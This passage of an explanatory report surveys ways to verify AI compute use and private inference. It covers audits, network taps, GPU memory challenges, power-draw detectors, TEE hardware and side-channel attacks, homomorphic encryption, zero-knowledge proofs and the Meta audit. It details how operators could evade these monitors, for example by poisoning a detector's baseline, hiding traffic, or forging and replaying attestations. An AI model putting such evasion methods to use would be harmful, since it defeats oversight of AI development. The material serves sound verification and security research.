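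MIRI's draft treaty sets its "strict threshold" at a total of $10^{24}$ operations. To keep hidden work below that total for a year, an auditor would have to rule out diversion of more than about 0.32% of capacity, or 32 of the 10,000 GPUs. This calculation is rough and somewhat pessimistic, because real training rarely runs at a chip's full speed. But the same 1% would need more than three years to reach $10^{25}$ operations, the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

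The verification needed also depends on who might cheat. A commercial customer mostly fears a host that cuts corners. Verification under a treaty has to work against a government that owns the building, can open the machines and may have influence over the chip makers. Gloria Z concedes that a company gains little by defending its product against such an opponent. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rated twenty ways of governing AI while it is in use. Fifteen already have commercial building blocks, but Ansari judged none of the twenty adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself.

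### Checking a sample of the work

The proposed remedies are meant to account for all of a data centre's capacity. None is complete, but an operator's false report would have to be consistent with all of them.

One way to verify declared work is to run some of it again. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a scheme in which an operator reports enough about a job for a data centre trusted by both sides to repeat it. Ideally, the trusted centre would report only whether the results matched. The auditor can choose jobs at random and doesn't need to check many. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate that if 0.1% of records are false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of catching at least one, however many records there are.

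Sampling finds false records but can't find work that has no record. Cankaya and colleagues address this with a device that sits on every cable between the data centre and the outside world. It hashes all the traffic and gives the auditor only the hashes. The auditor later picks some of the hashes, and the operator must produce the data behind each one and show that declared work explains it. An optical splitter lets the operator see everything that goes to the auditor, so neither side has to trust the other's processor. The device also rewrites the timing and headers of packets, where an operator could otherwise hide messages.

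An operator could still train a model in secret inside such a centre, but would have trouble getting it out. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) discusses placing taps closer to the chips, on individual servers or even on a chip's connection to its memory, where they could record samples of the chips' computations.

These proposals are at an early stage. Cankaya and colleagues have a design and think a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. Gloria Z notes that researchers have shown some promising TEE-based techniques with a small model on an ordinary processor, but still need to test them with frontier models in real services. AI calculations also don't always repeat exactly, so an operator could hide some information in the small differences.

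Recomputing a request also requires that somebody kept it. In the network-tap design, the operator stores all the hashed traffic for as long as the agreement requires. A service such as Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which deletes each prompt after answering it, would have nothing to recompute. It could keep encrypted copies that only another sealed machine could open, but it would then be storing what its users wrote.

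### Testing what a chip's memory holds

A timed memory challenge checks whether a GPU is free to do hidden work. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, describe one that doesn't depend on trusting either the chip or its host:

1. The auditor fills a large part of the GPU's memory with random data that can't be compressed.
2. At an unpredictable moment, the auditor sends a fresh random number and asks for a hash that depends on both the number and the stored data. Calculating it requires many scattered reads from the data.
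3. If the data is still in the GPU's fast memory, the answer arrives quickly. If the operator has moved it elsewhere to make room for a model, the GPU has to fetch it over a slower connection, and the answer is late.

On an NVIDIA H100 with 60 gigabytes of challenge data, the delay was more than 350 milliseconds, which is easy to measure. In a test on the same GPU, a model with 72 billion parameters pushed some of the challenge data out of the fast memory, and the resulting delay made the model detectable.

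Legitimate work also needs the memory, so the method seems best suited to chips that the operator has declared idle. For a chip in use, the auditor could treat the declared model's weights as the challenge data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests using network taps to check that most of a cluster's memory holds particular weights. Monfared and colleagues left error rates for later work. An auditor checking 10,000 GPUs would need those rates, because even one false alarm per thousand challenges would mean about ten false accusations every round.

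### Reading the power supply

A power meter sits outside the chip, and its readings don't pass through any software the operator controls. Auditors can use these readings to estimate how much computation took place or, with much better results so far, to recognise what kind it was.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how much hidden computing a meter can't exclude. The difficulty is that an operation has no fixed energy cost. Lower-precision numbers take less energy, for example, and so does multiplying by zero. An operator can do the declared work in the cheapest way, while the auditor has to allow for the most expensive, and can spend the difference on something else. As a fraction of the machine's capacity, the most it could hide is

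$$\beta(h)=\min\left[\,h\,\frac{r_{\text{high}}-r_{\text{low}}}{c}+b,\;(1-h)\,\gamma\right].$$

Here $h$ is the share of capacity that the declared work uses, $r_{\text{high}}$ and $r_{\text{low}}$ are the most and least energy that a declared operation can use, and $c$ is the least energy that a hidden operation can use. The small term $b$ allows for uncertainty about the power that the machine draws when idle, and $\gamma$ is the speed of the hidden operations relative to the declared ones. The expression before the comma is the limit set by spare energy, and the one after it is the limit set by spare time.

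On NVIDIA A100 chips, a declared operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while the hidden operation that needed the least energy used 0.51. With $b \approx 0.26$ and $\gamma = 2$, the worst case occurs when declared work takes up 42% of the machine's capacity, which gives $\beta = 1.16$. $\beta$ can exceed 1 because the hidden work uses a number format that the chip processes twice as fast.

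That is an upper bound, which an operator might not be able to reach, but Kimpson and colleagues also constructed a schedule that hid at least 41%. Under their strictest assumptions, which include letting the auditor rerun the declared work, the bound fell to 5.9%. In the imaginary data centre with 10,000 GPUs, 5.9% of capacity would still reach $10^{24}$ operations in about 20 days. The auditor there needed to rule out anything above 0.32%, so total energy use is far too imprecise a measure.

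Recognising the kind of work a GPU is doing looks more promising. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor around the cable supplying one NVIDIA H200. A detector learned the current's normal pattern during declared work (inference and idling), without any examples of hidden training, and raised an alarm at anything different. It caught all 188 scored episodes in which training alternated with inference, typically within 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. Kimpson contrasts this with two earlier detectors that other researchers had built to recognise training itself. Those were 97% and 98% accurate in ordinary conditions, but one caught only 43% of training under a disguise it had not seen.

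The weak point is the recording of normal work, which the auditor has to make on the operator's machine. If the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the detector learns to ignore training. In one test, Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold. The detector then missed every part of one hidden run. Alarms on declared work might have revealed the problem, but there were none. Auditors would have to supervise the recording and keep testing the detector with disguised training of their own. The experiment was also limited to a single GPU, a small model with 168 million parameters, and evasions that didn't adapt to the detector. An operator that serves many models would have to declare and record every kind of work, and nobody yet knows how well the method would work in that case.

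### Building the accounting into chips

The most direct remedy would be for each chip to count its own operations and sign the total. An auditor could add up the totals and compare them with the declared work, which would reveal a hidden virtual machine. Gloria Z mentions a stricter version in which a chip performs only as many operations as its licence allows, then stops until somebody renews the licence. Other proposals would add a small component beside the chip's memory to monitor traffic, or put the whole processor in a tamper-proof enclosure.

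Current GPUs can't reliably record their own use. According to Monfared and colleagues, even the H100 has no sealed usage log, and whoever controls the host can reset, forge or suppress the counters it does have. More detailed counters might also harm privacy. Researchers have already extracted secrets from trusted execution environments using performance counters, whose values vary with the data a program processes.

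*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates the use of sealed GPUs for checking AI workloads as still needing research and development. It describes them as better suited to a bounded test on one GPU than to certifying a training run spread over hundreds or thousands. That would make them a reasonable basis for the sealed audits of single models, but a poor one for a treaty. A new chip feature would also not cover chips already in use, whereas an auditor could add power sensors and network taps to existing data centres.

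## Whether the chips can be trusted, and whether encryption could replace them

Sealed inference and sealed audits both assume that a trusted execution environment (TEE) isolates what its maker says it isolates. In the autumn of 2025, academic researchers published three attacks that broke this isolation on the main server processors, using equipment a hobbyist could afford. The attacks undermine some uses of TEEs more than others. They also raise the question of whether encryption could do the same job without trusted chips.

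### Tapping the memory

A TEE encrypts data before it leaves the processor for the memory chips, so tapping the connection should reveal nothing useful. In all three attacks, researchers tapped it with an interposer, a small circuit board placed between a memory module and its slot, and obtained a great deal of information.

An earlier estimate put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built theirs for under $1,000 from second-hand parts. Keysight (2025), which makes electronic test equipment, gives about the same price for WireTap and under $50 for Battering RAM.

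| Attack | Equipment cost | Products affected | What it exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Under $50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, on servers with older DDR4 memory | Readable contents of SGX memory; false attestation on SEV-SNP |
| WireTap | About $1,000 | Intel SGX, on servers with DDR4 memory | The keys that SGX machines use to sign attestations |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, on servers with newer DDR5 memory; NVIDIA's confidential mode, indirectly | Intel attestation keys; a signing key from software inside an AMD confidential virtual machine |

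The weakness behind these attacks is deterministic encryption. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) explains that current server TEEs always encrypt the same data at the same memory address to the same ciphertext, as long as the key doesn't change. Suppose a sealed program keeps writing either "approve" or "reject" to one address. Somebody watching the connection can't decrypt either word, but sees two patterns recur. If the outcome of one decision is public, the watcher can work out which pattern means which word and then read all the other decisions.

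Intel's older SGX for personal computers avoided this by varying the encryption with every write. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel weakened the server version to raise the amount of encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. That change made the attacks possible, but AI models need the extra memory. Even a small language model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes. Intel has indicated that it can't fix the weakness with a microcode update, and Sakurai thinks that, as of 2026, waiting for better hardware is unrealistic.

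Extracting an attestation key is worse than reading one machine's memory. A thief with such a key can pass off an exposed machine as genuine SGX hardware, according to the WireTap researchers quoted in The Hacker News (2025). Chuang and colleagues took keys from Intel machines whose security status was fully up to date. They then ran a chatbot interface with no TEE protection, and it still passed NVIDIA's attestation. They did this by forging the Intel report and presenting a genuine NVIDIA report from a different computer, without breaking NVIDIA's chip.

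For the contract-review app described earlier, every check could succeed and the app could still send the draft settlement to an unprotected machine.

NVIDIA's GPUs have a different weak point. *Confidential Prompting* (Li, Gim and Zhong, 2024) notes that their confidential mode encrypts data travelling to and from the GPU but not data in the GPU's own memory. That memory is in the same package as the processor, which makes it much harder to tap than a memory module in a slot. Even so, NVIDIA excludes sophisticated physical attacks from the threats it promises to stop.

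### What the chip makers answered

Intel and AMD replied that they had never promised to stop attacks of this kind. Intel pointed to a 2021 publication that stated the limits of its memory encryption, and declined to list WireTap and Battering RAM in the public catalogue of security flaws. It said an integrity mode on its newer processors gives some protection against attacks that tamper with memory, such as Battering RAM. In *TEE.fail* (2025), a notice about the third attack, Intel acknowledged that the attack extended to the fourth and fifth generations of Xeon processors and to Xeon 6, but did not change its position.

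AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) is equally brief and announces no fixes. AMD gave the same answer in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, its response to a team that included several of the Battering RAM researchers. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes another attack that needs physical access, which puts it outside what AMD says it protects against. The company still released updates for it in December 2025, perhaps because new firmware could fix it.

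Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) objects that physical access is a threat that secure enclaves, another name for TEEs, are supposed to withstand. Customers rent them to avoid having to trust the company that houses the machines. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's technology, explains that the design assumes the host will not tamper with the running hardware, but does not trust the same host to operate the hypervisor. It therefore protects customers from a cloud employee who attacks through software, but not from one who physically tampers with the machine.

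The chip makers are right about what they promised, but the companies that build AI services on their chips often promise more. Google presents user data in its Private AI Compute as inaccessible even to Google. The system uses AMD-based TEEs and runs in buildings Google owns, so the claim depends partly on Google not tampering with its own servers. Google probably doesn't tamper with them, and guards and cameras make it hard for one employee to do so alone. But users still have to rely on the company's discipline, which the hardware was supposed to replace.

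An attacker also wouldn't need to own the building, because brief access would be enough, the Battering RAM team told SecurityWeek. It listed rogue cloud employees, data-centre technicians and law enforcement as possible attackers, along with anyone who could tamper with memory modules during manufacturing or shipping.

### Attacks through software alone

Guards and cameras don't help against an attacker who works remotely. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, used only software to extract the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan chips derive their attestation keys. Milan was the first generation to support SEV-SNP. With the secret, an attacker can forge a valid report that claims any firmware version, and so get past an app that rejects outdated firmware.

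AMD answered in April 2026 that it saw no need to act, because the attack depends on another one that exploits a previously disclosed flaw. This isn't very convincing, because AMD designed these keys so that a break in old firmware would not endanger the attestations of newer firmware, and that protection failed. The result doesn't automatically apply to AMD's later chips, but a cautious customer could refuse all Milan machines.

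Other attacks leave the encryption and keys intact and infer secrets from side effects. In *TDXRay*, Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) showed that a malicious host can reconstruct most of a prompt sent to a language model running inside Intel TDX. The host does this by observing the pattern of the sealed machine's memory use while it splits the prompt into tokens, which is possible because the two still share caches and other hardware. The reconstructed text was on average 91.5% similar to the original for Meta's Llama 3.2 and 94.2% similar for Google's Gemma 3.

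The tests used small virtual machines with the processor speed fixed to reduce noise, so a busy commercial server might be harder to read. But a confidential GPU wouldn't have helped, because tokenisation usually happens on the main processor before the GPU receives anything. Hornetz and colleagues notified Apple, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI in November 2025.

This leak has a practical software fix, which deterministic encryption does not. The researchers built a tokeniser whose memory use looks the same whatever the prompt contains, and found the slowdown acceptable. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) says that developers can prevent such attacks inside the TEE by following its guidance, and AMD's *TDXRay* (2026) also refers developers to existing best practices. Both companies leave prevention to the developers of the AI service, and the program that handles the prompt after the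 tokeniser may have its own leak.

Apple's rules for the host's own software provide a second layer of protection for the version of Private Cloud Compute that runs on Google's machines with Intel TDX, because an attack like TDXRay requires control of the host.

### What encrypted traffic reveals

Someone outside the data centre can also learn something from encrypted traffic. A chatbot usually sends its answer in pieces as the model generates them. TLS encryption hides the content of each piece but not its size or arrival time. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025), a paper by two Microsoft researchers, tested whether sizes and arrival times were enough to reveal the topic of a chat to an internet provider, a government or somebody on the same Wi-Fi.

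The researchers used a language model to write 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering. They put each version to 28 commercial models 100 times, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions, and recorded only the encrypted traffic. They then trained classifiers to recognise the topic from packet sizes and timings. For 17 of the models, the best classifier scored above 98% on a measure that combines precision (the share of flagged chats that are on the topic) with recall (the share of chats on the topic that are flagged). Google's Gemini models and Amazon's Nova models leaked less, with scores of 82% to 84% and 71% to 78% respectively.

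For 17 models, McDonald and Bar Or also projected that if only one chat in 10,000 concerned the topic, an eavesdropper could catch 5% to 20% of the relevant chats with no false alarms.

The last part goes further than the data support. Even if none of the 11,716 ordinary questions had caused a false alarm, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 3,900, at 95% confidence. At that rate, someone watching 10,000 ordinary chats might get two or three false alarms. They would also have at most a one-in-five chance of catching the one chat they were looking for. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025) acknowledges that the estimates are projections limited by the amount and variety of data. It also reports that the attack improved with more training data, which a government could easily collect.

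Providers responded fairly quickly. OpenAI, and then Microsoft's Azure, began adding random text of varying length to each piece of an answer to disguise its size. Mistral introduced something similar, and xAI also deployed protections. Microsoft judged that Azure's fix had weakened the attack enough that it was no longer a practical risk. McDonald and Bar Or tested random padding, sending tokens in groups and injecting extra packets, and found that each weakened the attack but none stopped it completely.

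Techniques that speed up models can cause related leaks. Schneier on Security's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* describes a study of speculative decoding, in which a system guesses several tokens ahead and then checks them. More than 75% of the time, the researchers could tell from the traffic which of 50 known prompts a user had sent.

Putting the model in a TEE doesn't change any of this, because the traffic leaves the TEE on its way to the user. A service that streams its answers from a TEE needs the same padding as an ordinary one. Users who are worried can turn streaming off, but they then have to wait for the whole answer.

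### The chip maker's signing key

Every attestation depends on a chain of certificates that ends with the company that made the chip. Whoever controls that company's root signing key could certify a chip that doesn't exist, and software everywhere would accept the fake chip's reports. The key is a single point of trust, because checking the certificates below it would not expose the fraud.

The maker could also build a hidden weakness into the chip itself. Chip designs are proprietary, so outsiders would have little chance of finding it. Gloria Z thinks the biggest problem with using TEEs for oversight is that hardware is hard to audit.

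This risk is tolerable between a company and its customers. A hospital that uses a sealed AI service mainly worries about the provider and the host. Intel has little use for the hospital's records and would lose far more than one customer if it were caught signing false certificates. A dishonest host would need Intel's help and has no obvious way to get it.

An auditor is in a weaker position, because a provider that runs its own servers has physical access and a reason to cheat. If the provider can extract the key from one of its own machines with $1,000 of equipment, it doesn't need Intel's root key. Sealed audits therefore work best in a building that the provider doesn't control, or with somebody watching the machine.

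The problem is hardest for states. Intel, AMD, NVIDIA, Apple and Google are all American companies. If the United States and China agreed to limit the training of powerful models, Chinese inspectors would have to accept signatures that the American government might obtain by order or by theft. American inspectors would have the same difficulty with chips made in China. The inspected government would also own the machines, so it could use any of the physical attacks. It would have more reason to try than any company, because a rival that believed a false report might not discover the mistake until it was far behind.

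### Making the hardware easier to trust

Apple inspects its Private Cloud Compute machines from the factory onwards. During production, it photographs the circuit boards with X-ray and optical imaging, stores the images permanently and uses software to compare them with reference images. It repeats this on a sample of machines after they enter service. An added circuit board should be visible in these images, but the sample may not include the altered machine, and someone could remove the board before the next inspection.

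Apple relies more on records in the newer part of the system, where Google supplies the hardware. Apple's hardware ledger is meant to guard against supply-chain tampering. A list of approved machines is also a good defense against stolen keys. An attacker with a second-hand server and an extracted key can produce a convincing report, but the chip it describes won't be on the list.

Other companies can build such lists too. In Sakurai's design, the organisation that runs a machine signs a certificate for the chip's unique identifier. The user checks the attestation as before, then confirms that its identifier matches the certificate. This adds about 5 milliseconds and works with Intel, AMD and Arm designs. Intel offers something similar for its own chips, and AMD lets cloud companies use a signing key that identifies them. Chuang and colleagues report that several services have moved towards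 such checks since TEE.fail.

With this remedy, customers who adopted TEEs to avoid trusting whoever ran the machines now need a certificate showing that someone trustworthy runs them. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can reach the organisation's own machines. The certificate stops a stranger from impersonating Google, but it doesn't protect customers from Google itself.

Apple's rule that two independent vendors must vouch for the most sensitive components also helps, though less than it seems. An attacker with a 1% chance of subverting each vendor would have a one in 10,000 chance of subverting both only if the two chances were unrelated, and they aren't if the attacker is the US government and both vendors are American. The two vendors' reports must also come from the same machine. TEE.fail got past NVIDIA's attestation by pairing a real, borrowed NVIDIA report with a forged Intel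 one.

Open chip designs would address the suspicion that a maker has hidden something. OpenTitan is an open-source design for a root of trust, the small security component that attestation depends on. Anybody can study it for flaws, and two rival governments could in principle agree on it. They would still need to know that the factory followed the design, which may mean cutting open a random sample of chips and examining them under a microscope. OpenTitan also doesn't cover the processor and GPU that run the model, and their makers show little sign of publishing those designs.

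### Computing on data that stays encrypted

Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) would remove the need to trust the machine with readable text. The server calculates directly on encrypted data and returns an encrypted answer, which only the holder of the secret key can read.

A toy version shows how this is possible. Suppose a user wants a server to add 3 and 4 without learning either number, and picks 1,001 as a secret key:

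1. To hide the 3, the user adds a random multiple of 10, say 40, and a random multiple of the key, say 57 × 1,001. The result is 57,100.
2. To hide the 4, the user adds 70 and 23 × 1,001, which gives 23,097.
3. The server adds the two encrypted numbers and returns 80,197.
4. The user divides by 1,001 and keeps the remainder, 117. Its last digit is 7, the correct answer.

The multiples of the key disappear in the division, and the multiples of 10 don't affect the last digit. These multiples of 10 are the "noise", which makes the key hard to work out from the encrypted numbers. Real systems use far larger numbers and a different structure, but they also depend on noise.

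Noise is the main reason FHE is slow. The two encrypted numbers have remainders of 43 and 74. Adding them gives 117, which is below 1,001. Multiplying them gives 3,182, which is too large, so the remainder wraps round to 179 and the user reads 9 instead of the correct last digit, 2. A language model performs billions of multiplications for every token. In 2009 the cryptographer Craig Gentry showed how to reduce the noise without decrypting the data, in a step called bootstrapping. The user gives the server an encrypted copy of the secret key, and the server runs the decryption procedure while everything stays encrypted. This produces a fresh encryption of the same number with less noise, but each step takes a lot of computing.

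Models also use functions, such as exponentials, that aren't made of additions and multiplications, so engineers have to replace them with approximations. *Private LLM Inference with Homomorphic Encryption* (Lim, Agrawal and El Abbadi, 2026) lists efficient multiplication of encrypted matrices as a remaining difficulty. In 2024, Li and colleagues said the overhead was too high for practical use.

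Encrypted inference has sped up quickly since. *A Scalable Multi-GPU Framework for Encrypted Large-Model Inference* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a system designed to run fast on ordinary GPUs instead of specially made chips. The system took 134 seconds on eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs to process a prompt of 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words. Bel-0, from the company Belfort, runs a model with 8 billion parameters at 1.7 tokens a second, also on eight B200s. That figure is for generating the answer, not processing the prompt, so the two can't be compared directly. At Bel-0's speed, a 300-token answer would take about three minutes, which makes encrypted inference usable for a patient person and no longer just a laboratory exercise.

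Bel-0 still requires a great deal of computation. In the sealed-audit experiment by Schnabl and colleagues, an unprotected model of the same size produced 202 tokens a second on one GPU. Bel-0 is about 120 times slower, even though it runs on eight newer GPUs.

Key size may be a worse obstacle than speed. To calculate on encrypted data, the server needs evaluation keys, which include the encrypted copy of the secret key used in bootstrapping. Bel-0 needs about 45 gigabytes of them for each secret key. A user would need five hours to upload them over a 20-megabit connection. A B200 has roughly 180 gigabytes of memory, so the keys of 32 users would fill all eight GPUs and leave no room for the model.

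Belfort avoids this in its preview by having all users share a key. Anyone who obtained the secret key could decrypt everyone's prompts, so the preview demonstrates the method's speed much better than its privacy. A commercial service would have to shrink the keys or keep most of them in slower storage.

One compromise is to encrypt only part of the prompt, which takes less computation. The paralegal could send a long standard contract in readable form and encrypt only the names and sums in her client's version. Researchers using this approach on eight consumer GPUs processed 128 encrypted tokens in 15 seconds and then produced about one token a second. But the user has to decide which parts are sensitive, and people often get this wrong.

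FHE also doesn't show that the server did the calculation the provider promised. A provider could run a smaller, cheaper model on the encrypted prompt, and the user would receive a properly encrypted but worse answer.

### Proving a result without showing the model

Zero-knowledge proofs deal with that second problem. They let one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the information that makes it true. For an AI model, the statement might be that a particular set of secret weights produced this answer from this prompt.

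Checking a calculation can be much cheaper than repeating it. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose a provider claims that $C$ is the product of two matrices $A$ and $B$. The checker picks a random column of numbers $r$ and tests whether

$$A(Br) = Cr.$$

If the claim is false, it will almost certainly fail the test. For matrices with $n$ rows and columns, the ordinary method of multiplication takes about $n^3$ steps, while the test takes only about $3n^2$. With $n = 10{,}000$, the test takes less than one 3,000th of the work. Running this test requires seeing the matrices, but a zero-knowledge proof applies the same kind of random check to numbers that stay hidden.

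In a live service, it could work like this:

1. The provider publishes a commitment to its weights, a short value that fixes them without revealing them.
2. The user sends a prompt, and the provider runs the model and returns the answer.
3. The provider also computes a proof that the committed weights produced this answer.
4. The user or an auditor checks the proof, with no need to trust the provider's hardware.

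Producing the proof takes most of the time. Gloria Z puts the slowdown at several orders of magnitude. The system zkLLM, which Sun, Li and Zhang published in 2024, could prove a complete run of a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes, and the proof took up less than 200 kilobytes. At 15 minutes each, one machine could prove only 96 answers a day, though newer systems are probably faster.

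Proving every chat this way would be impractical, but spot checks are reasonable. The network-tap proposal by Cankaya and colleagues called for 3,200 random checks to find false records in a data centre. At 15 minutes each, those would take 800 hours on one machine, or about a day on 34. These figures understate the work for the largest models, which have far more than 13 billion parameters. The provider would also have to keep the sampled prompts until it had proved the answers.

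An audit can use the same method to prove a test score or a fact about training data. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which a provider commits to both its data and its weights, and proves that training on the data produced the weights. The provider can then answer an auditor's question, such as whether the dataset contains a certain copyrighted work, and prove that the answer is right. The paper demonstrates the system on image classifiers and simple recommendation systems, which are much simpler than a frontier language model.

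The method has a more basic limitation for sealed audits, because the provider has to run the calculation and so sees the auditor's questions. The proof protects only the weights, while a TEE can protect both. Even a valid proof for every answer can't show what else the provider did, such as whether it kept copies of the prompts.

### How the three compare

| | Trusted execution environments | Fully homomorphic encryption | Zero-knowledge proofs |
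|---|---|---|---|
| What it hides | Prompts, answers and weights from the host; prompts and answers from the provider too, if the software is built that way | Prompts and answers from both provider and host | Weights or training data from users and auditors; the provider still sees prompts |
| What it proves | Which software the machine loaded | Nothing about which model ran | That the committed model produced a given answer or score |
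| Cost | About 1% to 5% in the best reported cases with large models | About 120 times slower for Bel-0, on eight GPUs instead of one, plus 45 gigabytes of keys per secret key | Up to 15 minutes per run for 13 billion parameters, as of 2024 |
| Who must be trusted | The chip maker, and everyone with physical access | Whoever holds the secret key, and whoever wrote the software on the user's device | For the result, only the mathematics and the checking software; for privacy, the provider |

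The choice between TEEs and homomorphic encryption also affects whether anyone can check for misuse. Inside a TEE, a classifier can scan a prompt and send the provider a short alert. Under homomorphic encryption, the server can run the same classifier, but the result is encrypted with the user's key, so the provider would have to ask the user to decrypt it to find out whether they had requested help with a cyberattack.

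## Whether outsiders can check the software inside

Even on a flawless chip, a valid attestation can come from a program that lets its operator log in and read prompts. RedPill, a small service that sells sealed inference, had roughly this problem in May 2026, according to *Is private inference real yet?*, Andrew Miller's dashboard of daily tests of such services. RedPill's models from the company Phala ran on a development version of the operating system that included a remote login service, and a start-up script installed whatever login key the operator supplied. The attestation was accurate because the measurement included the script, but a customer who checked only that the attestation was valid would have missed the problem.

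### From source code to a running machine

To rely on a sealed service without trusting the provider, outsiders have to establish five things:

1. The source code does what the provider promises. Somebody has to read it, which is slow if the program is large and impossible if the code is secret.
2. The program file came from that source code. The best proof is a reproducible build, a way of compiling software so that anyone with the source code gets the identical file. Without one, a provider could publish harmless code and run something else.
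3. The file's fingerprint is in the public log, and everyone sees the same log. Otherwise the provider could show researchers one list and users' phones another.
4. The machine that answers the user is running that file now. An old report, or one from a different machine, doesn't establish this.
5. No setting outside the measurement can change what the program does. If one can, two machines with the same fingerprint may behave quite differently.

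A phone can check the log entry and the attestation automatically. The other checks require people who can read code, and most users have to hope that someone has done them.

### Trail of Bits' audit of Meta

The most detailed public account of how these checks fail comes from Trail of Bits, a security firm that Meta hired to examine Private Processing, its sealed system for WhatsApp, before launch. Six consultants spent 12 engineer-weeks on the review in February 2025, with full access to the source code and to working machines. They assumed that the attacker might be a Meta engineer. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) reports 28 problems and rates eight as high severity, four as medium, four as low and 12 as informational.

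The auditors found no sign that Meta could read user data during processing or kept any afterwards. The serious problems they found were ways a determined insider could bypass the design. They did not test physical attacks or examine the software of the relay company, the log operator or the chip makers.

**Settings outside the measurement.** When a sealed machine started, it read configuration files from a disk image that the host supplied. One file set environment variables, which are named settings that a program reads as it starts. On Linux, the variable LD_PRELOAD makes a program load extra code. A Meta engineer with access to the host could have set that variable and disguised the extra code as one of the data files the machine copied in. That code would have had full control of the machine. The attestation would have looked the same because the measurement didn't cover the disk image.

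The auditors found a similar vulnerability in the tables that tell an operating system what hardware is attached. The host also supplied these tables, which can contain small programs. The auditors used one such program to write a value of their choice into the sealed machine's memory. The machines also turned on their NVIDIA GPUs' confidential mode without checking the GPUs' attestation, so a fake GPU could have copied everything it received.

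Meta fixed all three. The machine now accepts only variables on a fixed list and rejects values with unusual characters. The measurement now includes the expected hash of the hardware tables, and the GPU must pass attestation before the main service starts. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) concludes more generally that developers should either measure whatever a sealed machine loads or treat it as hostile.

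Meta's attestation exchange left out a random number from the user's app that would have prevented old reports from being reused. Hess and colleagues describe how an engineer could have exploited the omission. The engineer buys an ordinary AMD server chip, runs Meta's genuine software on it and breaks into it in private, where failed attempts attract no attention. The break-in yields a private key and a valid report. The engineer then installs an unprotected computer in Meta's network. This computer sends the report to users' phones and reads their messages before passing them to the real service. One successful break-in would have been enough, because the same key and report would have kept working.

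Meta now puts a random number from each connection into the report, which fixes the replay problem but doesn't stop someone who has stolen a chip's signing key. Researchers had already published keys from compromised AMD chips, and at the time of the audit WhatsApp accepted any genuine AMD chip, wherever it was. Meta has since started listing its approved chips in an outside log. The auditors counted this as a partial fix, since outsiders still can't confirm that a listed chip is intact.

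**Programs that nobody else could rebuild.** Meta's engineers compiled the bootloader, which starts the operating system, by hand and kept it in internal storage. The bootloader is supposed to check the full 32-byte hash of the files it starts. Suppose an engineer replaced it with a version that checked only the first four bytes. The engineer could then try small variations of a malicious start-up file until one had the right four bytes, which would take about

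$$2^{32} \approx 4.3 \times 10^{9}$$

attempts. At a million attempts a second, that is about 72 minutes. The altered bootloader would have its own correct entry in the public log and would pass every normal test. The auditors thought that a single engineer could have added malicious code in such a way that even Meta's own security engineers would probably never find it.

Meta has since automated its builds, begun recording the exact versions of the outside software it uses, and based the program that runs the model on vLLM, which is open source. These changes make it much harder for one engineer to add something unnoticed. But when Trail of Bits finished its review, outsiders still couldn't rebuild the complete system from source code, so they couldn't rule out that Meta itself had added something.

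Meta fixed 16 of the 28 problems before launch and partly fixed four, including the lack of reproducible builds and the checks on chip identity. It left eight open, none above low severity. One of the eight is that splitting text into tokens may leak the text to the host, which TDXRay later demonstrated on Intel's chips.

The security firm NCC Group spent 115 person-days on a second audit of the same system, according to CyberInsider's *WhatsApp's AI system passes security audit but with asterisks*. NCC Group (2025) reported 21 findings, including that the host could attach unnecessary network connections to a sealed machine, through which private data might leave. Trail of Bits' 28 findings did not include this one, so even a thorough audit with full access can miss a way for private data to get out.

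### What each company publishes

Meta's auditors saw everything because Meta was paying them. Everyone else has to work with what a provider chooses to release:

| Service | What outsiders can examine |
|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | Every production release, the source code of some components, and tools for running the releases on a Mac |
| Meta Private Processing | Program files, for eligible researchers, and two audit reports |
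| Google Private AI Compute | A summary of an outside audit |
| Confer | Open source code |
| OpenAI Private Inference (trial) | No technical details at the time of the announcement |

Apple has gone furthest in letting outsiders check its software. In October 2024 it opened a research environment that runs Private Cloud Compute's software in a virtual machine on an ordinary Mac with an Apple chip and at least 16 gigabytes of memory. According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, researchers can check the log for consistency, download each release, start it, send it requests and modify it to see how it behaves. The published source code includes the parts that create and check attestations and the filter that decides which log messages may leave a server.

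Apple also pays people who find security flaws. The top reward is $1 million, for a remote attack that runs code of the attacker's choice with any permissions. Gaining access to users' requests from outside the protected system earns up to $250,000. Running code that attestation doesn't cover earns up to $100,000, which seems low for an attack that would make the public log useless.

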